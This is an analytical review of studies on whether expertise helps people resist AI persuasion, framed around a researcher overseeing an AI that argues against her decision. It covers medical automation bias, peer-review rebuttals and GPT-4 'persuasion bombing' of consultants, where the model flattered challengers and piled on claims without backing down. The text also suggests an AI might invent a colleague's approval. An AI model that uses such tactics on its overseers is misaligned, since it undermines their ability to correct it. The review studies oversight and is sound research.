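The comparison with debaters and canvassers has a larger sample and measured how much people knew about the issue before the conversation. The AI's lead over human persuaders varied significantly with only two of 14 listener characteristics, which were knowledge of the issue and prior agreement with the position. The lead fell from 7.0 percentage points at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 at the 75th. It fell from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement to 3.7 at the 75th, probably in part because people who already agreed had less room to move.

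The AI's lead is its effect minus the humans' effect, so the drop from 7.0 to 5.4 could mean that the AI was less persuasive or that the humans were more persuasive. The drop alone therefore does not show that knowledge protects people from AI. In the article, Hackenburg and colleagues give the lead for each group, but not the AI's own effect. The invented figures below show two patterns that would both produce the published leads. In each, the AI's average effect is 13.9 points, as in the first two studies.

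| Possible pattern | Effect of AI, less to more knowledge | Effect of humans, less to more knowledge | AI's lead, less to more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge weakens all persuasion equally | 15.7 to 12.1 | 8.7 to 6.7 | 7.0 to 5.4 |
| Knowledge helps only the human persuaders | 13.9 to 13.9 | 6.9 to 8.5 | 7.0 to 5.4 |

In the first pattern, knowledgeable people resist the AI somewhat better, and in the second, knowledge doesn't protect them. Knowledgeable listeners may just have understood the debaters' short messages more easily, while less informed listeners needed the AI's longer explanations.

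The leads imply that the AI moved knowledgeable people by at least 5.4 points, unless the human persuaders pushed those people away from the position. So the AI could still persuade people who knew more about an issue than most of the public. But the 75th percentile of the public is well below specialist level. The policy positions also had no right answers, so these figures can't show whether knowledge helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

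### People who enjoy thinking

In the reasoning experiments, need for cognition predicted resistance to persuasion better than expertise did. Participants in the first three experiments filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, which measured need for cognition and nine other traits. People whose need for cognition was one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it. After a correction for testing ten traits, the effect on confidence remained significant, but the effect on switching narrowly missed significance (P = 0.054).

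Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent AI takes effort, and that people who dislike thinking hard are less willing to make that effort. They measured this dislike with only three items, such as whether people agreed that they would rather do something that requires little thought. Its effect is also small compared with the effect of learning that an adviser had been wrong every time.

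A larger study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Participants who reported changing their opinions more had a higher need for cognition, trusted AI more, and were more agreeable and extraverted.

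Jones and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a conversation, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people afterwards how much the conversation had changed their views. Someone who enjoys thinking might be more likely to notice a small change, or to say that an interesting conversation had influenced them. Participants' conviction in their initial positions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, which fits this explanation.

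The elaboration likelihood model offers another explanation. If a high need for cognition makes people examine arguments more closely, it should make them easier to persuade with good arguments and harder to persuade with bad ones. In the reasoning experiments, the AI often defended a false answer. A model discussing climate change may have had sound points, though a classifier flagged logical fallacies in about one in six messages from models and people alike. In any case, the title of the Italian study is too strong, since a link between personality and self-reported change can't show that AI persuades *only* susceptible people.

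The Italian sample may also contain few people who dislike thinking. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, each of which required ten messages from the participant, and people who found this tedious presumably dropped out. I trust the reasoning experiments more on whether need for cognition reduces switching, because they recorded the switches. Neither study establishes whether it improves discrimination, which matters more to an overseer. The conflict between the two studies is directly relevant to a researcher, who probably has a high need for cognition.

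### Knowing how language models work

An overseer may know something about the persuader as well as the subject. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tested the effect of knowing about the persuader in a study of 274 American adults. Half of them played the part of a language model in an interactive tutorial, where they predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers and chose between responses as if a reward depended on the choice. The tutorial also showed how models use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

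A chatbot then asked each participant for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without giving any particular reason, or steered them towards a hotel marked as "featured". The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, so the true effect could be very small.

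The tutorial group gave in less often in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, which looks more like general resistance than an ability to tell which requests deserve money. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to charity than the control group (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause (about $43 compared with $61). This would suggest discernment if it held up, but each figure comes from a small group, and the tutorial may have changed who paid.

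Participants in the experiment also rated their own expertise in AI. Higher ratings were associated with slightly lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.90), but the interval, 0.67 to 1.20, is consistent with useful protection, no effect, or a small increase in risk. Education made no clear difference either (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.83 to 1.25).

The researcher trains language models for a living, so she already knows what the tutorial teaches, including that developers reward models for answers people like. That may make her more suspicious of the memo, which would help if the improvement comes from leaked questions but mislead her if the improvement is real. To find out which, she needs to know about the test questions and the training text, which the tutorial didn't cover.

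## Doctors and consultants who use AI in their own work

Most of the people in the experiments on subject knowledge had no professional training in the subject they were judging. Doctors and management consultants are closer to the researcher's position, because they get AI advice on problems they solve for a living. The medical experiments show fairly well how often experts accept wrong advice, but that advice usually came without an argument. The best-known study of consultants recorded long arguments from an AI, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether those arguments persuaded the consultants.

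### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Testing whether wrong advice misleads experts requires giving them wrong advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, asked 50 American physicians to make decisions about a patient with chest pain, shown in a video, and then to reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. Like the researcher, the doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice. But when the advice is good, a doctor who copies it does as well as one who thinks it through, so better answers can't show which the doctors did.

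Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

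*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 scans of the arteries in the brain, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The table shows the results of both experiments by the readers' experience. The mammogram figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

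| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans with a false alarm rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram results are usually cited as evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. They also provide some evidence about how well readers told correct suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose that category about 80% of the time, so the senior radiologists rejected correct suggestions no more often than the juniors did. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers may have followed it up to 80% of the time, as often as they followed a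 correct one. The very experienced readers followed it at most 54.5% of the time, so they look more like the discerning specialists described earlier than the stubborn ones.

Skill probably explains part of that difference. A radiologist who reads mammograms well would be right more often even without a suggestion, just as most of the truth advantage in the quiz with Claude came from what people already knew.

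The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% also exaggerates the harm done by wrong suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, makes clear that the higher figure is the accuracy with correct suggestions, which presumably helped. If, for example, a senior radiologist working alone would be right 70% of the time, the wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not 37. A 25-point drop among the most experienced readers would still be serious.

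The aneurysm experiment has the better comparison, because the same people also read the scans without AI. False alarms had a large effect on the inexperienced readers, a small one on the middle group and none on the very experienced. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which must mean about three readers per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real 15-point drop among the experts.

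Other medical evidence suggests that experts are unlikely to be completely immune to wrong advice from a computer. The review for sonographers describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary medication. The clinicians could have read the heart tracing themselves.

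### Why seniority helps more in some tasks

Doctors with more training can be much less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed written descriptions of breast cancer cases with the help of deliberately wrong AI estimates. The odds ratio for following those estimates was 0.09 for the more senior residents compared with the junior ones. If the junior residents had followed half of the wrong estimates, the senior residents would have followed about 8%. This effect is much stronger than the mammogram experiment suggests, but the sample was small, and even the senior residents were not yet specialists.

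Some of the variation may be explained by how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check independently. An expert who suspects a false alarm on a brain scan can look at the marked spot again and see an ordinary branching artery. But a BI-RADS category sums up several features of a breast image, so a radiologist who looks again may still be unsure.

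The same review describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the level without advice. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. A system that is usually right can therefore raise a hospital's overall accuracy while making its doctors less accurate on the cases the system gets wrong.

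Doctors seem to lean towards accepting suggested diagnoses. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggestion than to reject an incorrect one. If, for example, they accepted 80% of the correct suggestions and rejected 60% of the incorrect ones, they would be distinguishing between the two but still accepting 40% of the incorrect ones. The order in which correct and incorrect suggestions appeared made no difference. Similarly, in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record hardly mattered unless participants learned the right answers.

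The mammogram experiment supports the concern that junior doctors may accept AI errors and suggests that consultants may too, though some clinicians think of this mainly as a problem for juniors. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised the danger of confident AI errors, and a consultant surgeon worried that a junior doctor might not feel able to question one.

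### A recommendation is not an argument

In most of these experiments, the expert received a category, a mark on an image or a number, with no reasons given. Such a recommendation can influence a doctor only through trust in its source. The researcher's AI system sends her two pages of reasons for resuming the experiments, and it can answer her objections. *Rethinking Professional Information Processing in the Age of Generative AI* (Kang, 2026) makes the same distinction between older decision aids, which gave professionals computations or structured recommendations, and generative AI, which gives them a finished judgement and an argument for it. Kang proposes that the argument itself anchors the professional's reasoning, but the proposal is theoretical and has no data behind it.

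Trust in a bare recommendation can be reasonable. A radiologist who has seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and knows she misjudges about one mammogram in five, has good reason to defer to the eleventh. Her mistake would be to defer just as readily when a suggestion doesn't fit the image. So the medical trials are good evidence about automation bias, but almost no evidence about whether a specialist can find the flaw in a wrong argument.

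Wrong advice could be more dangerous when an AI argues for it. In the reasoning experiments, confident people gave up correct answers far more often after a conversation than after a one-line hint. If doctors respond similarly, a system that argues could mislead them more often than the systems in the medical studies did.

But reasons also give a specialist something to check, which a bare category does not. If a system wrongly rates a mammogram as suspicious and cites a cluster of calcium deposits near the edge, a radiologist can look there and see that there isn't one. A layperson couldn't, so a false reason might persuade a novice but alert an expert to the error.

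Research on AI explanations in medicine gives limited help in choosing between these possibilities. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. According to the review of medical education, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Unlike a memo, a map of pixels can't answer an objection or cite a published result, so these experiments didn't test how doctors respond to a sustained case for a wrong diagnosis.

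### How GPT-4 answered sceptical consultants

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and four co-authors from business schools in the United States and Britain, examines sustained argument. The researchers studied staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. GPT-4 had no instruction to defend a side, unlike the persuaders in the quiz experiments. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the model's replies by the rhetorical tactics in them.

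*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh published by MIT's business school, describes how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned its answers. It first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort and transparency, but kept the recommendation. Under continued questioning it used a wider mix of tactics, such as showing its calculations, comparing the options with precise-looking figures and writing "we" as if it and the consultant were partners. Randazzo and colleagues call this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

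The first of these responses matches the mechanism in the political experiments, where models that made more claims were more persuasive. Here the AI added claims because someone had expressed doubt. This is a problem for overseers, because the most natural way to check a memo is to ask questions about it, and each answer may contain several more claims to check.

Accounts of the study differ on how many consultants took part. Walsh gives 72, as does Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, which summarises the working paper. Stackpole's *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244. *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on checking AI output, also gives 244 and adds that there were 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's answers. Losey's *Report on the First Scientific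 Experiment* (2024) gives 244 consultants for an earlier experiment with AI at BCG, so the two studies may share participants.

The most likely explanation is that 244 consultants worked with GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who attempted to validate the model's outputs, and 132 attempts would be just under two each. The 4,339 prompts would average about 18 each across 244 people, which is plausible for one business case, but about 60 each across 72. However, Walsh attributes all the prompts to the 72, so this explanation remains an inference from the figures.

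If the inference is right, 172 of the 244 consultants, or about 70%, never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation. Some may have checked its analysis against the company's data themselves, and others may have agreed with it for good reasons. But reviewers who never question an AI could be a bigger weakness in human review generally than those who question it and whom it then tries to persuade.

### Whether the consultants gave in

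Hila Lifshitz, one of the co-authors, concludes in Walsh's article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." A human in the loop is a person who checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. To support her conclusion, the study would have to show that consultants changed their minds when GPT-4 was wrong, and that they would have done so less often if GPT-4 had answered differently.

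The published findings describe what GPT-4 said in the conversations. Walsh reports no switch rate and mentions no comparison group, and neither do the summaries by Stackpole and by MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. The latter says only that the tactics "could overwhelm" users into overriding their own judgement. Later retellings are less careful. By November 2026, Holtz and Hobson (2026) were telling listeners of *The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors*, a podcast for communications staff, that AI can "persuade experts to abandon sound judgments". That may be true, but the published findings list the arguments experts heard and don't show how many of them gave in.

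In Walsh's article, Randazzo describes people who are either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Someone who was persuaded would defend the answer, while someone who was worn down still thinks it is wrong and could say so later. Both make the same decision at the time, so to tell them apart, an experiment would have to ask consultants what they believed as well as what they recommended.

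Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4's refusal to back down might have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable view. The researchers who ran the earlier BCG experiment did mark answers to their business case as right or wrong, and consultants and GPT-4, acting as graders, agreed on over 95% of them. This shows that graders could recognise the expected answer, but not that it was the only defensible one, which is the point Downes questions.

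He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer responds much as people do. Many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, and a model that answers "why?" with more reasons is doing what the user asked. Some firmness is also desirable, because a model that dropped every recommendation when someone doubted it would be useless as an adviser, and a researcher could talk it out of a correct result. The troubling behaviour is defending wrong answers as hard as right ones, and measuring it requires both replies where the model was right and replies where it was wrong.

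A better test would ask each consultant for a recommendation before and after the conversation. The experimenters could randomly assign some consultants to ordinary GPT-4 and others to a version told to list the evidence against its answer whenever someone challenged it. They could then count how many consultants in each group switched from the right brand to a wrong one, and how many switched the other way. The existing study has conversations with ordinary GPT-4 but none with the modified version.

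Another limit is that the model, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and developers have since changed how their models respond to users. Flattery was prominent in the consultants' conversations, but in the reasoning experiments it was much rarer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. Newer models may well send more information per reply, however, so the heavy use of statistics is more likely to have persisted than the apologies.

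Walsh passes on several remedies from the researchers, including training employees to recognise persuasive tactics and asking the model for neutral, academic replies. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues count against both, since neither warning participants nor instructing the AI to inform made it clearly less persuasive. Checking facts outside the chat looks sounder, because employees then see the evidence itself rather than the AI's account of it. Using a second model to criticise the first also looks sounder, since human judges did better with debate than with a single advocate.

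### How close the two professions come to research oversight

Like the researcher, radiologists and consultants know the kind of problem they are looking at, are responsible for the result, and have an AI that can produce a plausible answer faster than they can. The consultants are more like her in one respect, because they were questioning an analysis that GPT-4 had written itself. A radiologist's AI comments on a patient's scan, and rejecting the comment doesn't stop the AI from doing anything.

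The radiologist, on the other hand, has the whole mammogram on her screen and can check the AI's advice against it. The researcher sees only the results that the AI system selected for its memo, unless she goes to the logs. If people defer more when checking is harder, as the medical review reports, the researcher may rely on the system more than a senior radiologist would, even with equal expertise.

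She has also already made a decision, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the suggestion while they were making up their minds. The 45.5% is therefore how often they reached the right judgement despite a wrong suggestion, not how often they kept a correct judgement they had already formed. Giving up a decision she has announced and defended is harder than adopting a suggestion early on, so she might be more resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones.

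The researcher also has more time than the radiologists did. They made their mistakes while judging 50 images quickly, whereas she could spend two days on a single memo, which gives her more chance to use what she knows. Clinicians often don't have that much time, and researchers wouldn't either if the AI system sent a new memo every hour.

The largest difference may be in the kind of experience each group has. A senior radiologist has read many thousands of mammograms and has learned from biopsies how a good number of them turned out. Consultants rarely get that kind of feedback, since nobody finds out how well the other brand would have done. Researchers are somewhere in between. They can answer some questions by rerunning an experiment, but they spend much of their time on questions that nobody has answered before. If seniority protected the radiologists because they had seen so many similar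 images, ten years in a research field may protect an overseer less, particularly when the AI's argument concerns a method that is only a few months old.

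## Researchers judging research in their own field

Other researchers resemble the researcher who stopped the filtering experiments more closely than doctors or consultants do. The ideal study would ask scientists or engineers for a technical judgement in their own field, then have an AI argue against it with a randomly chosen half of them. It would count how many changed their minds when the AI was right and when it was wrong. No published experiment seems to have done this.

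Several studies come close to testing whether AI can persuade researchers about work in their own field, but each lacks something important. Peer reviewers judge such work and then read arguments against their judgement, but those arguments come from human authors. One conference gave reviewers AI-written comments, but the AI didn't argue for a verdict. Other studies asked specialists to grade ideas, papers and proofs written by AI, usually without recording what the specialists believed beforehand.

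### How often rebuttals change reviewers' scores

At large machine learning and language technology conferences, three to five specialists typically score each paper. The authors can then answer the criticisms in a rebuttal, and the reviewers can change their scores. A reviewer reading a rebuttal is in much the same position as the researcher when the memo arrives, because she has given a verdict with reasons and someone who wants a different verdict is replying to her reasons.

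Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, compared scores before and after rebuttals at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, did the same for two years of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Conference | Reviews | Score raised | Score unchanged | Score lowered |
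|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 87% | 6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 81% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 75% | 1% |

At ACL, as many scores fell as rose, and the average stayed at 3.17 on a six-point scale. Reviewers seem to have strongly resisted the authors' arguments. They could also read each other's reviews at this stage, which seems to have influenced them more than the rebuttals did. When Gao and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which scores would change, the best predictors were the reviewer's own first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Information about the authors' reply improved the predictions only slightly.

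At ICLR, nearly all the score changes were increases. Authors there can revise the paper during the discussion, which lasted about three weeks in 2025, so a higher score may be a fair response to a better paper. Other conferences fall in between. According to figures in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), 41% of the 2,273 rebuttals at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2020 left the paper's average score unchanged, and only 8% moved it by half a point or more.

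Many unchanged scores may come from reviewers who never joined the discussion. The ICLR 2025 figures imply that about 40% of the reviewers who posted a reply raised their score, compared with 6% of those who didn't. Some who replied probably did so only because they had already decided to raise their score. But the gap is so large that the 75% in the table probably overstates how often reviewers resist an argument they have read properly. The scale also hides small changes of mind, because ICLR reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A reviewer at 3 who found the rebuttal slightly convincing could not move to 4.

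Kargaran and colleagues also found that disagreement between reviewers shrank by 9% to 10% after the rebuttals, and by more than 40% for papers chosen for talks. Authors seem to benefit from pointing out such disagreement. In *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), a study of ICLR 2022, 29% of rebuttals that mentioned another reviewer led to a higher score, compared with 21% of the rest. Authors mention another reviewer mainly when that reviewer liked the paper, so the mention itself may explain only part of the difference. Still, an AI system could try a similar tactic by telling the researcher that a colleague had approved a nearly identical experiment.

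The rebuttal data are decent evidence that reviewers generally resist human arguments, particularly at ACL. They are much weaker evidence of how well reviewers discriminate between good and bad arguments, because nobody established which of the original reviews were mistaken. Reviewers also often disagree about what a good paper is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that when the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

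Some evidence suggests that reviewers respond to the quality of the argument. In the ACL data, authors generally thanked the reviewers and promised changes, but those whose scores rose also pointed to particular lines and tables. Kargaran and colleagues likewise found that replies backed by evidence did better than vague ones. A discerning reviewer would respond this way, since an author with a good answer can usually show where it is. But a language model can cite line numbers in support of almost any position, so a reviewer who has learned to trust specific replies may be poorly prepared for an AI that always writes them.

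### Four months of arguing about existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how much specialists change their minds when people argue with them for months. It brought together 169 forecasters to estimate the risks to humanity over the next century. Some were specialists in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. They had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported minimal convergence and the largest disagreement on AI, where the experts thought extinction much more likely than the superforecasters did. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

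In a follow-up on the dispute about AI, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that a lack of information couldn't explain this gap, because extensive exposure to opposing views hadn't changed people's beliefs dramatically.

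The experts in both exercises were generally resistant to persuasion, but this doesn't show that expertise made them so, since the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade. The exercises also can't show whether the experts could tell good arguments from bad ones, because nobody will know for decades which estimates were right. The two groups' estimates are so far apart that at least one group must have judged the evidence badly, and months of argument didn't correct the error.

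The tournament also complicates the finding that people change their minds when a persuader gives them more information. Its participants had more information than anyone could read, and their views barely changed. They may already have known most of the arguments, whereas a member of the public talking to a chatbot about a policy hears many arguments for the first time. The researcher has probably heard most of the arguments about leaked test questions too, although she hasn't seen the particular results in the memo. Her dispute is also much easier to settle, since she can test the models on new questions.

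### An AI that commented on reviews

The largest randomised trial in which an AI tried to influence specialists' written judgements took place at ICLR 2025. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive private comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The comments arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Reviewers knew an AI had written the comments and could ignore them.

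| Outcome | AI feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer revised the review | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewer edited at least one score before the rebuttals | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewer edited at least one score during the rebuttals | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Conference accepted the paper | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The 26.6% leaves out about 3,500 selected reviews that never received comments, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. If those reviews are counted and we assume none of their reviewers made a revision, the rate is still 22%. So the feedback clearly caused many reviewers to edit their text, but it had very little effect on their scores. The difference in score edits before the rebuttals was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 135 reviews out of more than 22,000, and neither the average score nor the acceptance rate changed significantly.

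Revising a review in response to the AI's feedback doesn't show that a reviewer was persuaded, because the AI had no verdict to argue for. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to flag rude remarks, point out passages reviewers might have missed, and ask reviewers to make vague comments more specific. It didn't see the reviewers' scores, and it wasn't meant to suggest new criticisms. A reviewer who followed its advice usually made the same objection more clearly. When two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after substantial revision, without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

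The published examples show that a revision can be weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI answered that the paper already had a table with results for one Llama model. The reviewer then revised the question to ask about a newer Llama model. The reviewer seems to have accepted the correction but still wanted more experiments.

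Another reviewer complained that the paper tested only one kind of visual task. The AI suggested two questions about other tasks, and the reviewer added both almost word for word. This suggests that specialists may readily adopt an AI's wording when it supports what they already think. The trial didn't include a memo that contradicted a specialist's view, so it doesn't show how they would respond to one.

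The trial does not show that reviewers generally resist AI advice, or that they can tell good advice from bad. They took up only about 18% of the AI's 69,836 suggestions, but those who ignored a request to be more specific may just have been busy. Automated checks removed poor feedback before reviewers saw it, so the trial could not compare how they responded to good and bad advice.

A later trial, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether access to AI changes reviewers' verdicts. It randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to a policy that banned language models or one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the other policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. In a survey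 afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of the others said they had used a language model.

On those figures, a very large difference in AI use did not change the average verdict. But the actual difference in use was probably smaller. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. These percentages are rough too, because detectors often flag human text that an AI has only polished.

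Reviewers who choose to use AI seem to give slightly higher scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. But generous reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the ICML trial is better evidence about cause. Both policies in that trial barred reviewers from asking a model to judge the paper. Although 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use, the model was usually a reading aid rather than a persuader. The trial therefore does not show that reviewers can resist AI persuasion or tell good AI arguments from bad ones.

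### Research ideas and papers written by AI

An AI-written paper can mislead a specialist even if nobody argues for it afterwards, because a paper is itself an argument that its results are new and correct. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas for new projects and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The researchers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human experts', though slightly less feasible.

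This is the opposite of what a reflex against AI would produce, though the reviewers couldn't have shown one because they didn't know who had written each idea. It is harder to say whether the ratings show good judgement. Novelty can't be checked against a known answer, and an idea can look new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. Si and colleagues acknowledge that experts find novelty hard to judge, and propose having researchers carry out the ideas to see whether the ratings predict how the ideas turn out.

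In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to look for plagiarism in research documents written by AI, and the experts found a significant amount. Some of the plagiarized documents had already passed several rounds of filtering and expert review. Automatic plagiarism detectors did badly. Gupta and Pruthi thank Si for releasing the code for generating proposals, so their results bear fairly directly on the earlier novelty ratings.

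Specialists could tell copied ideas from original ones when they were looking for copying, but ordinary expert review missed some cases. This matters because the researcher is likely to look for the problem she already suspects. If the memo thoroughly addresses leaked questions, she may check that answer carefully and overlook a badly tuned comparison model.

Reviewers can also miss errors that have nothing to do with AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted into a paper. That is very poor discrimination, at least for that flaw, and it makes the resistance in the rebuttal data less reassuring, since a reviewer who missed an error can resist an author's reply and still be wrong.

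Human reviewers may have better taste than AI reviewers, however. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had human judges compare 15 pairs of papers with the same keywords, one written by people and the other by a language model. It chose the pairs that AI reviewers had scored furthest apart. The human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%, whereas AI reviewers tended to favour papers written by AI. The percentages fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the difference is real, it is modest evidence that the judges could tell better papers from worse ones, assuming the human papers were better.

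Knowing or suspecting that an AI wrote something may change how specialists judge it. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), human reviewers rate weak papers lower when they contain detectable AI text, but don't do the same to strong papers. The lower ratings could be sound judgment, if careless use of AI goes with weak research, or a prejudice that only affects papers without other merits. No study has tested whether a statement about AI use changes human reviewers' ratings of the same paper. The answer would matter to an overseer, who always knows that the memo comes from an AI.

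### Flawed proofs and expert referees

Mathematical proofs are a better test than novelty of whether experts can tell good work from bad, because specialists can usually agree on whether a proof works. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 experts in the relevant fields then refereed the 39 resulting solutions, with at least two reading each. Code names hid which system had written each proof from the referees, but the editors who issued the final verdicts knew.

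The referees rejected many solutions, but seven of the ten problems received at least one that passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One solution to a problem about random processes impressed the referees and took a different approach from the human proof. The referees seem to have distinguished good solutions from bad ones, although nobody checked their verdicts against an independent standard.

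In the wrong solutions, the AI systems often worked through routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by claiming that a key step followed from "standard arguments". They also cited papers that didn't contain the result in question. A non-specialist might find such a proof convincing because most of it is correct and carefully written, but a specialist knows which step is hard and can go straight to it. Similarly, the researcher would know which of the memo's 37 claims matters most.

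Abouzaid and colleagues also had a useful rule for separating small errors from serious ones. If a competent mathematician could fix an error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction, the solution needed minor revisions. Otherwise, it needed major ones. An overseer could apply the same rule to an AI system's mistakes by asking whether she would let the system correct an error without checking the result.

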